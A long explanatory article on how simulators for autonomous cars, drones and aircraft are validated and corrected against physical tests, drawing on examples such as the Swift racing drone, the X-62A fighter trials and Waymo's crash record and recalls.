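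A simulator can match every available test and still be wrong outside the tested conditions. Suppose the team wants to extend its claim to wet roads, where the tyres can slow the car by at most 5.9 metres per second squared. One simulator includes this limit, while another assumes that the car always slows as hard as its software commands. In gentle braking tests at 4 metres per second squared, both correctly predict a braking distance of 24 metres from 50 km/h, so the team cannot tell from these tests which simulator to trust. If the software commands 8 metres per second squared in an emergency, the simulator with the limit predicts 16.4 metres and the one without it predicts 12.1.

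In this case, testing the components separately solves the problem. A driver can brake as hard as possible on an empty wet track without endangering anyone, and the team can test the lidar with a dummy in a rain chamber. These tests cover severe conditions for each part, but they don't show how the parts behave together. For instance, hard braking might tip the lidar so far forward that it stops detecting the pedestrian.

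A team can test the parts of a dangerous event together by staging milder versions, using a soft dummy, a lower speed or more room, and then checking whether the simulator predicts how the result changes as the test becomes harder. Holding out a random sample of these tests measures how well the simulator fills in the gaps between known results. To check whether it can extrapolate by 10 km/h, the team can calibrate it on tests at 20, 30 and 40 km/h, then predict the result at 50 before running that test. Success would be some reason to trust a prediction for 60 km/h, but much weaker support for one at 100. Milder tests also reveal little about behaviour that only appears in real danger, such as a pedestrian freezing.

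Crash data can cover the most severe events. The team reconstructs a crash in the simulator and compares the impact speed, the damage and the final positions with the record. Because several reconstructions may fit the same crash, agreement is less convincing than a correct prediction. Most crashes also involve human drivers, so they can help validate models of tyres, vehicles and pedestrians but not models of an automated car's sensors. Better records should help, and the late amendment to the UN rules also required automated vehicles to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

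These methods have different weaknesses, so together they can support a cautious extrapolation. They work best where a well-understood physical law connects the mild case to the severe one, as with braking distance. No such law exists for human behaviour or neural networks, and a small change in conditions can produce a completely different response.

### How much weight should simulated evidence carry?

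Those who want simulation to be a main part of the safety case argue that road tests before deployment cannot cover enough miles, track tests cover few scenarios, and only a simulator can run the thousands of variations that a broad claim requires. The UN rules give this view legal backing by treating virtual testing as one of three kinds of evidence, but they do not rank the three or state how much of a safety case may depend on simulation.

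Others see simulation mainly as a way to find failures. A simulated collision is useful even if the simulator is often wrong, because engineers can repeat it on a track and discard it if it was a false alarm. A simulated pass is harder to use as evidence that a car is safe, because the simulator has to be right about every kind of failure that matters, including those nobody has thought to check.

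Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, takes a position between these two. In *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (2018), he and Michael Wagner argue that neither brute-force road testing nor simulation alone is likely to provide enough assurance for full-scale deployment. They recommend using more realistic tests to check the assumptions and simplifications of less realistic ones, not just to repeat a sample of the simulated tests. Koopman also led the drafting of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. It requires a safety case, in which developers can use simulation as evidence if they also argue that the simulation is valid.

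A calculation shows why this advice makes sense. Suppose a million simulated crossings produce no collision. If the simulator were perfect, the risk would be below about three per million, with 95% confidence. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulated lidar detects dark coats too easily. If it does, the real car would fail in half of the encounters where a dark coat matters, which make up one encounter in 500. That possibility alone adds an average of

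0.05 × 0.5 × 1/500 = 50 per million

to the estimated risk. Another million simulated crossings would not change this figure. But five track tests with a dark coat would, because a car with this fault would pass all five only once in 32 times. If it passes them all, the chance that the fault exists falls from 5% to about 0.16%, and the added risk falls to about 1.6 per million. Five tests with randomly chosen pedestrians would probably include no dark coat at a critical distance, so they would leave the figure almost unchanged.

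The initial 5% is a judgment, and experts could reasonably disagree about it. The calculation also covers only a fault that somebody suspected. Koopman has warned that many extremely rare surprises may together account for much of the remaining risk, and no list of targeted tests can include them all.

Simulation can also provide stronger evidence for some claims in a safety case than for others. For the crossing pedestrian, a validated simulator could supply most of the evidence that the car stops in time once it has detected her. Simulated results should count for much less as evidence that the car detects her at all, which developers can test better with recordings of real pedestrians.

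## How are the simulator and the system improved together?

When a physical test contradicts a simulation, developers can use the disagreement to improve both the simulator and the system. They train and test the system in simulation, run selected physical tests, and trace each disagreement to the component that caused it. Then they correct the simulator, retrain or repair the system, and repeat the earlier tests. If the results hold, they widen the conditions, for example from dry roads to wet ones for a car, and start again.

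### One turn of the loop

Suppose the simulated car stops from 50 km/h in 12.3 metres, but the real car needs 15.1 metres on the track. The real car's log shows that the brakes took effect 0.2 seconds after detection, compared with 0.1 in the simulator, and that the car slowed by 7.8 metres per second squared instead of 8.8. Each error accounts for about 1.4 metres of the difference. Without the log, the team might have attributed the whole difference to friction.

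If the cause is still unclear from the log, engineers can replay parts of the test. They can give the recorded brake commands to the simulated car. If the car still stops too early, the vehicle model is wrong. They can also run the detector on the real camera images. If the detector finds the pedestrian as late as it did on the track, the simulated images were probably too easy.

Some disagreements are hard to resolve this way. One practitioner interviewed by Song and colleagues described critical failures that occur only occasionally and that nobody can reliably reproduce, and the interviewees knew of no general solution. Another had trouble getting complete logs from vehicles in other regions. It is also hard to tell whether a repair has fixed an intermittent failure. If the fault shows up in 5% of runs, a car that still has it will pass all 20 of 20 repeat tests about 36% of the time.

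Earlier results may no longer hold once the team corrects the simulator. With the longer delay and lower friction, every simulated crossing at 50 km/h in which the car stopped with less than 2.8 metres to spare now ends in a collision. The team therefore has to rerun its simulated tests before deciding what to repair. If it then makes the car brake on weaker evidence of a pedestrian, the car could also brake for shadows, so the team has to repeat the tests with harmless objects too, including tests the car used to pass easily.

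### Choosing physical tests

A team can afford only a few physical tests, so it looks for scenarios in which a disagreement is likely or would be informative. Thin safety margins are an obvious place to start. If the simulator's errors in stopping distance are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ, a simulated car that stops m metres short of the pedestrian would hit her in reality with probability

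P = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the credibility example above, where σ was 0.71 metres, a margin of two metres led to a collision about once in 400 times. For a margin of half a metre, the probability is about 24%. A track test of the closer case is therefore about 100 times as likely to expose a wrong verdict.

The team can also choose tests to measure the parameters that strongly affect the simulator's results. If the team is unsure about both the braking delay and the friction, it needs tests at different speeds, because the delay matters relatively more at low speed and the friction at high speed. Scenarios for which two simulators give different results are also worth testing on the track.

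All of these methods use simulators to decide where to test. If no simulator includes a certain fault, the margin looks large enough, the parameters look harmless and the simulators agree. In the experiment with the small car, rechecking only the simulated failures would have missed every real failure. So part of the test budget should go to scenarios drawn at random from the intended operating conditions, even though most of these tests will be uneventful.

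### Calibrating parameters

Calibration changes the numbers in a simulator and leaves its equations alone. For the braking car, dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives

d/v = t + v / (2μg)

which is a straight line in v. Its intercept is the delay and its slope depends only on friction. Suppose the real car stops in 6.09 metres from 30 km/h and in 21.03 metres from 60 km/h. The two values of d/v are 0.731 and 1.262 seconds, and the line through them gives a delay of 0.2 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.8. In practice, the team would use more speeds and repeat each test, because an error of only 10 centimetres in the shorter distance would move the estimates to about 0.22 seconds and 0.82.

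The same approach works for sensors and motors. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey fitted a small wheeled robot's simulated sensor readings to measurements from the real robot. For the motor controller, the three constants that made the simulated robot move most like the real one were those the real controller used. This was a good sign that the fit had found the actual mechanism rather than a set of errors that cancelled out.

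Calibration cannot add an effect that the equations leave out. If braking gets weaker as the brakes heat up, a model with constant friction can match the first stop or the tenth, but not both. The best-fitting value will lie in between, so the simulator will underestimate braking when the brakes are cold and overestimate it when they are hot.

### Learning a correction

Engineers can also keep the physical model and train a second model to predict its error. The simulator then computes

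next state = physical model's prediction + learned correction

This method helped Swift, an autonomous racing drone, beat human champions (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). The team first trained a control policy in simulation, then flew it on the real track for three runs, about 50 seconds in total, while motion-capture cameras measured the drone's true position.

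The team used the recordings to correct the simulator in two ways. To correct the drone's motion, the simulator looked up the five moments in the real flights most similar to the current state and thrust command, and added their average error in acceleration. The second correction reproduced errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, speed and orientation, which drifted when fast flight blurred the camera images. These errors varied from run to run, so the team fitted Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves, and drew a new error curve from them for each simulated flight. The simulated errors therefore persisted from one moment to the next, as the real ones did. The team then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator.

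A learned correction can capture effects that nobody knows how to write down, but it depends entirely on its data. A correction based on the five most similar recorded moments will always find five, even if none resembles the current one. In the same way, a correction fitted on dry asphalt will still return a number for ice. Kaufmann and colleagues say that the errors depend on the environment, the drone, the track and the sensors, so a team that changes any of these may need new flights. Learned corrections also make faults harder to locate, because a single correction can absorb the effects of wind, a bent propeller and a badly calibrated sensor.

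### Randomising the simulator

Developers use calibration and learned corrections to make the simulator more accurate. They can also train a policy that works even if the simulator is somewhat wrong, by varying the simulator's settings between runs. In this method, which roboticists call domain randomisation, developers may draw friction, mass, delay, lighting and sensor noise from chosen ranges and train the policy to maximise its average score across the sampled settings.

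A policy that must tolerate a range of road conditions has to drive more slowly in good ones if it cannot tell them apart. Suppose a hedge hides pedestrians until they are 14 metres away, and the braking delay is 0.1 seconds. With a friction coefficient of 0.9, a car can approach at up to 53 km/h and still stop in time. If the policy has to cope with any coefficient down to 0.5 and cannot measure it, the car must approach at no more than 40 km/h, even on dry days. Training on an average score may not produce that caution. If very slippery roads make up 1% of the simulated runs, a policy that drives faster and crashes in all of them may still score well, unless the penalty for a crash is large enough.

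Jakobi and colleagues tested an early form of the idea by using artificial evolution to develop neural networks that controlled a simulated Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. Artificial evolution repeatedly copies and alters the most successful candidates. The robot had to either avoid obstacles or find a lamp. For each task, they ran evolution five times with no noise in the simulated sensors and motors, five times with the amount of noise measured on the real robot, and five times with double that amount. They then loaded each of the 30 evolved networks onto the real robot and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

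| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Finding the lamp | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The averages are weak evidence because each group had only five networks and the scores were subjective. The individual failures are more convincing because Jakobi and colleagues could explain them. One network that evolved without noise drove the simulated robot round the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot never turned by quite the same angle twice, so it strayed from this route and ran into things because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

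A network evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors it used received slightly too little light to make it drive forward. In simulation, the extra noise kept pushing the readings over the threshold, so the robot advanced, but the real robot jittered on the spot. The network had evolved to rely on noise that the real world did not provide, so adding more noise than exists in reality did not simply make the controllers more cautious.

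Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with a policy trained in a randomised simulator. In simulated tests with more realistic aerodynamics or more realistic errors in the drone's position estimate, the randomised policy could not complete a single lap, while Swift finished every time. Swift had an advantage because it had trained with error models from the same real flights that supplied the noise for the tests. The other methods improved when they were given the same noise data, but only Swift completed the track reliably. The result is evidence against one choice of random settings on one very demanding task, and a slower drone might have done well with those settings.

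Randomisation leaves two kinds of error uncorrected. The first is missing behaviour, since widening the friction range doesn't prepare a policy for a pedestrian who freezes in the road if no simulated pedestrian does so. The second is unrealistic frequency. Good performance across random settings doesn't establish how often the policy will fail in reality, because those settings may not occur as often there as in training. To estimate risk, a team has to return to realistic frequencies.

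### Rebuilding scenes and adding virtual hazards

Developers can also build a simulator from a real place. In July 2026, the company World Labs described such a system in *Building Worlds That Train Robots*. According to the company, engineers record a robot, its sensors, its surroundings and demonstrations of a task, and the system rebuilds them as an interactive simulation. The engineers then send the same sequence of actions to the real and simulated robots and compare how the objects move. Once the movements match, they randomise the lighting, clutter, object positions and physics, starting from the measured scene, to create thousands of versions for training.

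World Labs reports that robots learned to pack boxes, route cables and move test tubes without any real-world training data. This claim applies only to the training of the policies, because the simulator itself used real recordings. In five of the tasks, the robot worked for an hour without help. That is impressive for objects as awkward as cables, but an hour without a failure is statistically compatible with an average of up to three failures an hour.

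The company also compared saved versions of its policies in 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials each. Half of the trials used cube positions like those in training, and half used positions outside that range. World Labs found that simulation ranked the versions correctly. But with 50 real trials per condition, two policies with success rates near 90% must differ by roughly 12 percentage points before the real results can separate them with confidence. The ranking is therefore good evidence of large improvements but weak evidence of small ones. World Labs writes that a useful simulation need not match real success rates exactly. This standard is reasonable for choosing between policies but inadequate for a safety claim.

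A scene rebuilt from a recording lacks anything that was absent when it was recorded. The system also has to infer weight and friction, which cameras can't measure directly, and several combinations of the two may fit the same demonstration. A small amount of real training data can make up for some of these errors. NVIDIA's *SimFoundry*, a project that also generates scenes for robot training, reports better policies when a little real data is mixed with the simulated data.

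Tests that mix real equipment with virtual hazards, such as the vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests described earlier, have different gaps. A virtual pedestrian still follows a script, and virtual objects have no physical effect on the vehicle. One of the champions who raced Swift said he could feel its turbulence when he flew close behind it, which he would not have felt behind a virtual opponent.

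### Why a changed policy needs new data

Whatever method a team uses to correct its simulator, the measurements come from a particular way of driving. Suppose the old software brakes early and gently, exceeding 7 metres per second squared in only one of every 1,000 recorded stops. The simulator, fitted to these recordings, is wrong only in those hard stops, so its error rate on the recordings is 0.1%. If the team then trains new software that brakes this hard in half of its stops, the same simulator's error rate can rise to 50%.

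Ross and Bagnell (2012), *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this problem mathematically and pointed out that training can drive a policy towards situations that the data barely covers. If a model makes a rarely recorded situation look better than it is, the policy that performs best in the model will lead the system into that situation.

Their remedy is a loop that extends a method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). In each round, half of the new measurements come from running the latest policy in the real system, and half come from an exploration distribution, a fixed source of varied situations such as an expert's driving. The team adds the new measurements to all the earlier ones, fits the model again and computes the next policy. Because the latest policy supplies half of each round's data, the model's average error under that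 policy can be at most twice its error on that round's data, compared with a factor of 500 in the braking example. This limit holds however much the driving has changed.

The guarantee compares the result with any other policy, for instance that of an expert driver. Let J be a policy's expected total cost, so that lower is better. Then

J(new policy) − J(comparison policy) ≤ p + cH(m + r)

Here p is how much worse the computed policies perform than the comparison policy in the models, and c is the largest ratio, over all situations, of how often the comparison policy meets a situation to how often the exploration data contain it. The best available model's average prediction error on all the data is m, and r is the regret, the extra error from not having known that model from the start. H is the factor γ/(1 − γ)² from the simulation lemma, multiplied by the range of costs in a single step.

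The bound is useful only under four conditions:

- At least one model of the chosen type predicts the collected data well, so that m is small.
- The planning method finds a nearly optimal policy for each model, so that p is small.
- The exploration data cover the situations that a good policy would meet, so that c is small.
- The fitting method is "no-regret", meaning that r shrinks towards zero over many rounds.

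Unlike earlier guarantees, this one does not require the model to be exactly right. If the loop fails to produce a good policy even though the other conditions hold, the team learns that no model of the chosen type fits the data and that it needs a different type.

The guarantee covers the best policy in the series or one chosen at random, but it covers the last policy only under further assumptions. It is also loose. With γ = 0.99, costs between 0 and 1 per step, c = 2, m = 0.001 and no other errors, the new policy could be worse than the comparison policy by about 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. The theorem therefore supports continuing to collect data under each new policy, but it cannot certify a rare-failure rate.

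Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter that stood in for the real system. In the hovering task, the loop learned a good policy with every exploration source they tried. Fitting a model once, using only data from the exploration source, worked with only one source in each version of the task. The loop also eventually outperformed the expert controller.

Later work relaxed or sharpened parts of the result. Talvitie observes in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* that planning is rarely near-optimal in complex problems, so the second condition often fails. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) gives algorithms that have tighter bounds and need less computation. Learned simulators also provide some evidence. The humanoid-robot company 1X reports that its world model evaluated policies more accurately when it had more data from the policies'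 own runs.

The recipe requires running each new policy on the physical system before anyone knows whether it is safe, which is a problem when the system is safety-critical. Low speeds, soft dummies and human supervisors reduce the danger, but they also limit the data. If a safety driver takes over just before a collision, the log ends where the simulator most needs to be checked.

### Swift and its successors

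After one round of correction, the Swift drone raced three champions on a 75-metre lap with seven gates, using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. Eight of its ten losses followed a collision with a gate or with the opponent. Kaufmann and colleagues note that Swift always flew for the fastest time, even with a lead to protect. Crashing in about a third of races is acceptable in a sport that rewards speed, but no passenger service could operate that way.

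In a second round, the team flew the corrected policy, measured the remaining errors and trained again. In simulation, the lap time changed by only about 0.02 seconds and the distance from the centre of the gates by about 9 centimetres. This suggests that a policy that hardly changes leads to the same situations, so new data add little. The simulator may still have been inaccurate in other situations. Swift relied on the track looking as it had in training, and it had not learned to recover from a crash.

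Teams have since raced autonomous drones outside the laboratory. At a 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi, MonoRace, a drone from Delft University of Technology, posted faster times than three former world champions. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that it was trained in a fast, simplified physics simulator without images, and that a separate program estimated the drone's position from its single camera. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* contrasts the outside competition track with the controlled setting of Swift's races.

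The next championship, in January 2026, was closer. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that the human pilot MinChan Kim and the drone of the team TII Racing had won four races each when the drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover. In Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره*, a researcher from the losing team explained that lighting that was not in the training can disturb the camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone can make the team's drone lose control. In a race between four autonomous drones the same day, two hit gates almost at once, a third spun off course and one finished.

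### The X-62A fighter trials

The United States military took a similar route with a full-size aircraft. In August 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a flight simulator at the end of a competition run by the research agency DARPA. In December 2022, successors of such programs flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 test flights that month.

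DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes AI agents flying a real aircraft in tests where the opponents and weapons were simulated. The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which it says saved a year or more. Skipping it was defensible mainly because a safety pilot on board could take control.

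An automatic system also limited what the AI could do. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the system monitors more than 200 limits and dates from the late 1990s, long before the AI programs. Because this protection did not depend on the AI software, engineers could change that software quickly. One team could fly a program, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours.

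In 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that there were more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, and that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

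Shield AI, one of the companies involved, describes one such change in *Autonomy for the World*. A lead engineer writes that the AI trained in millions of simulated dogfights a day and had to win more than 90% of its offensive matches. It then went through tests with real aircraft hardware before it flew. In the air, pilots found that it closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed based on the distance to the target. The engineers built this limit into the training, and precision and safety then improved. The simulator's score had apparently left out something the pilots considered important, so correcting the aerodynamics would not have fixed the problem.

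The trials are good evidence that a team can expose an AI system to real flight in stages without an accident. They are much weaker evidence of how reliable any one version was, because the software kept changing. Even if a single version had flown all 21 flights without a takeover, its true takeover rate could have been as high as 13% per flight.

In a later campaign, the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights against a real T-38. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that the AI received its targeting information from a live infrared sensor, which exposed the AI to real sensor errors. The Air Force also tested stronger constraints to keep AI programs within limits set by the operator.

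### What iteration can hide

If a team tunes a simulator and validates it on the same tests, the simulator will seem more accurate than it is, and repeatedly reducing the measured error can give a false impression of progress. For example, a team might fit five parameters of a linear model to ten track tests, where the random error in each test has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The typical error will be about 0.21 metres on those ten tests, but about 0.37 metres on new tests under the same conditions.

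Setting some tests aside solves this only until the team acts on the results. Suppose a simulator must predict each of 20 held-out tests to within one metre, and its overall miss rate is 10%. It has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the team changes the simulator after each failure and reruns the same tests, and the changes affect which tests it misses but not its overall miss rate, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 73%.

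The safest approach is to run the final check on new tests that the people who tune the simulator have not seen. A team can also plan for several attempts. In the credibility example, 60 track tests were enough to support a miss rate of at most about 5%, but only if the team made a single attempt. To allow ten attempts and keep the overall chance of a wrong approval at 5%, the team needs 104 tests without a miss in the successful attempt.

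Repairs can overfit in the same way. If the car misses a dummy in a dark coat and the team retrains the detector with images of that dummy, the car may learn to recognise the dummy but still miss people in dark coats. The team needs to repeat the original test to show that the fault has gone, and also to test new variations that were not used in the repair. MazraehKhatiri reports that the robot maker ANYbotics adopted the automated search for difficult scenarios as a check before each release. A search can generate new tests for each version, which makes it harder to tune the robot to a fixed list of tests.

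Held-out tests do not help with conditions that no test includes. If a fault appears in one crossing in 500, 60 random track tests will miss it about 89% of the time. Developers therefore extend the conditions in stages and keep the possible harm small at first. They may begin with low speeds and a safety driver, as the fighter trials began with defensive manoeuvres. They add dusk or rain only when the earlier conditions have produced no surprises.

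Developers also have to know which version of the simulator produced which result, partly because of the EU's certification rules. With good records, a team that corrects the simulator can rerun every test the system had passed and see which results change. It can also check the corrected simulator against old track logs with little effort, but logs used to tune the simulator can no longer serve as independent validation.

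After release, a team can check the simulator against data from the vehicles. Collisions should be too rare for a quick comparison, so the team would compare more common events. Suppose the simulator predicts 20 hard-braking events in the first 10,000 kilometres and the fleet records 35. Chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time, so the team should have reason to suspect a problem with the simulator, the assumed traffic or the car long before anyone is hurt.

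MazraehKhatiri developed a monitor that looks for warning signs during a drone's flight. Its neural network learns to reconstruct the control signals of normal flights, and the monitor raises an alarm when the network reconstructs the current signals badly. It detected uncertain behaviour with a precision of up to 96% and warned of danger up to 50 seconds ahead. Engineers can rebuild the flagged flights in simulation and use them as tests for later versions. However, in the data behind the monitor, at most 89% of unsafe states followed unusual navigation, so some came without this sign. A car that meets a pedestrian at 14 metres has only about one second to react, so the monitor is more useful there for collecting cases than for preventing the collision.

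### When to stop

No amount of iteration brings the error to zero, and a team can always run another test. A defensible stopping rule would apply to one release, in one set of conditions, and the team would write it down before seeing the results. It could require all of the following:

- The final versions of the simulator and the driving software pass every earlier safety test that still applies.
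- In a fresh random sample of physical tests, the simulator's errors stay within the tolerance often enough to support the claim.
- The team has explained every disagreement that could change a safety verdict, and new tests confirm the correction.
- The upper estimate of risk, including simulator errors and suspected faults, is below the limit in the safety case.

The random sample can also give an idea of how many surprises remain. A statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind of disagreement as

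number of kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

If 200 random tests produced six kinds of disagreement that occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next test reveals a new kind is 3%. That is too high to stop testing if a new kind could be dangerous. A low estimate would be encouraging, but 200 tests could not rule out kinds of disagreement that occur once in 1,000 crossings.

If the car fails one of the requirements, the team corrects the fault and draws a new sample for the next final check. It can also restrict the operational design domain, redesign the system or collect more data, all options in the testing process that Song and colleagues propose. Running out of money does not satisfy the rule, but a team that has met it on dry roads and cannot afford the wet-road tests could release the car for dry roads only, provided the car can reliably detect when rain starts and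 stop safely.

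## What has deployment shown about systems tested in simulation?

Once a system is in public use, outsiders can compare its safety record with what its developer expected. Waymo is the most useful case because it has the longest public record of driving with nobody at the wheel, and it says its software has driven billions of miles in simulation. Its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They have also made alarming mistakes that Waymo's testing did not prevent, and similar mistakes occurred after some of the company's fixes.

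### Injury crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 182 instead of 1,023), and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death (3 instead of 58). These counts include injuries to anyone inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault.

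The Waymo figures come from crash reports that the company must file with the federal government, and the human figures come from police records. Police never learn of an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the estimate for human drivers would be about 700 injury crashes and the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not make this adjustment for crashes in which an airbag inflated, where the reduction is also 82%. It does give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot between districts.

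Chance cannot explain the difference between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate. With 182 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles, while the human rate is 3.77. The comparison would have to be biased by a factor of more than five to account for the whole difference.

One objection is that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo accepts that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. In a study Waymo cites of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

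Outside analyses reach similar conclusions. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers at the insurer-funded IIHS judged for themselves which crashes were serious enough for police to record, and counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the crash rate per mile fell.

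Hawkins notes in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles. It also counts only crashes, so driving past a school bus while children are boarding doesn't affect the crash rate unless the car hits someone.

### Four explanations for a failure

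A failure on the road doesn't by itself show that a simulator was wrong. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Nobody had simulated the scenario.
- The developer had simulated it, but the simulator gave the wrong result.
- Testing had revealed the failure, and the developer judged the risk acceptable.
- The developer had already repaired the fault, and the repair worked in simulation but not on the road.

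An engineer with access to the company's records could often find out why simulation testing didn't prevent a failure by rebuilding the event in the simulator version the company used before release. If the old software fails there too, the simulator was good enough to show the problem, and the engineer can check the test logs to see whether anyone had run the scenario. If the old software passes, the simulator probably left out something that mattered.

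Outsiders have to rely mainly on regulators' statements and on the recall reports that manufacturers file with the regulator NHTSA. Waymo supplied the contents of three of these *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports*, which deal with school buses (25E084, 2025), flooded roads (26E026, 2026), and freeway construction (26E035, 2026).

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction |
|---|---|---|---|
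| Recall decision | 2 December 2025 | 24 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Fault | Car stopped or was stopping for a bus, then drove on while its lights flashed or its stop arm was out | Car slowed for a flooded lane on a faster road but did not stop | Car drove at speed into a construction zone |
| Remedy | New software, 5 to 17 November 2025 | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April 2026, with a final remedy to follow | New software, 16 to 29 June 2026, plus better handling of planned closures |
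| How Waymo tested the remedy | "Successful validation", with no method given | Not stated | Not stated |

### School buses

Waymo's cars have long had features that stop them from holding up buses. According to the company's filing, these features caused no problems around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on. The first known case occurred on 22 September.

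In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asked whether the violations were an old problem that Waymo had missed or a new one that its validation process had failed to catch. The filing shows that the fault in the recall was new, introduced by an update that Waymo's checks did not stop.

The filing does not describe those checks, so either of the first two explanations could be right. The fault would have been easy to miss because it appeared after the car had begun to yield. A simulated test that ended once the car stopped would have recorded a pass, much like the scripted cut-in test in the Autoware example. Or Waymo may have simulated the whole wait without the simulated bus triggering the wrong prediction.

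Waymo tolerated the fault for a while after finding it. Its engineers identified the cause in October, a committee approved the repair on 30 October, and the last cars received it on 17 November. The last of the 12 related citations dates from 14 November. But no public document suggests that Waymo knowingly accepted the fault before the August release.

The violations continued after the repair. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the regulator said most of the incidents occurred after the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

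At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it. On 12 January an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

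The repair in the recall would not have prevented this, since a human gave the car permission to go. Waymo would have had to include remote assistants and their mistakes in the system under test to find such a failure in simulation. The question also suggests that the software could not classify the bus's signals with confidence. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo had met with the district in December to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo may have lacked good enough real or simulated data on bus lights, but that is a guess.

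The public record shows that Waymo validated a repair and that violations continued, which supports a weak form of the fourth explanation. It doesn't show that the repair passed in simulation or that the same fault returned.

These violations probably occurred in only a small share of the cars' encounters with school buses. Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that meant at least 2,000, and the number was similar in the autumn, the 12 citations over seven weeks came from at least 14,000 encounters, a rate below one in 1,000. Unreported violations would raise the rate. At one in 1,000, a hundred staged encounters with a real bus would miss the fault about 90% of the time, so Waymo would have needed simulation, or a very large amount of supervised driving, to find it before release.

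### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's filing, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. The car had roughly the right information but made the wrong decision, so unrealistic sensor data in a simulator would not explain this failure.

The recall covers driverless software going back to March 2022. Waymo may never have tested a flooded lane on a fast road in that time. Its World Model could generate floods by February 2026, but that does not show what its release tests contained. Alternatively, Waymo may have chosen the behaviour deliberately, because most standing water is shallow and a car that stopped for every puddle on a 40 mph road could cause a rear-end collision. The filing does not directly support either explanation.

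Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. A month later, a sudden storm flooded parts of Atlanta. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that an empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's other triggers took effect. The remedy relied on a warning coming before the flooding, and even a perfectly accurate simulation of the driving software would not have tested that assumption.

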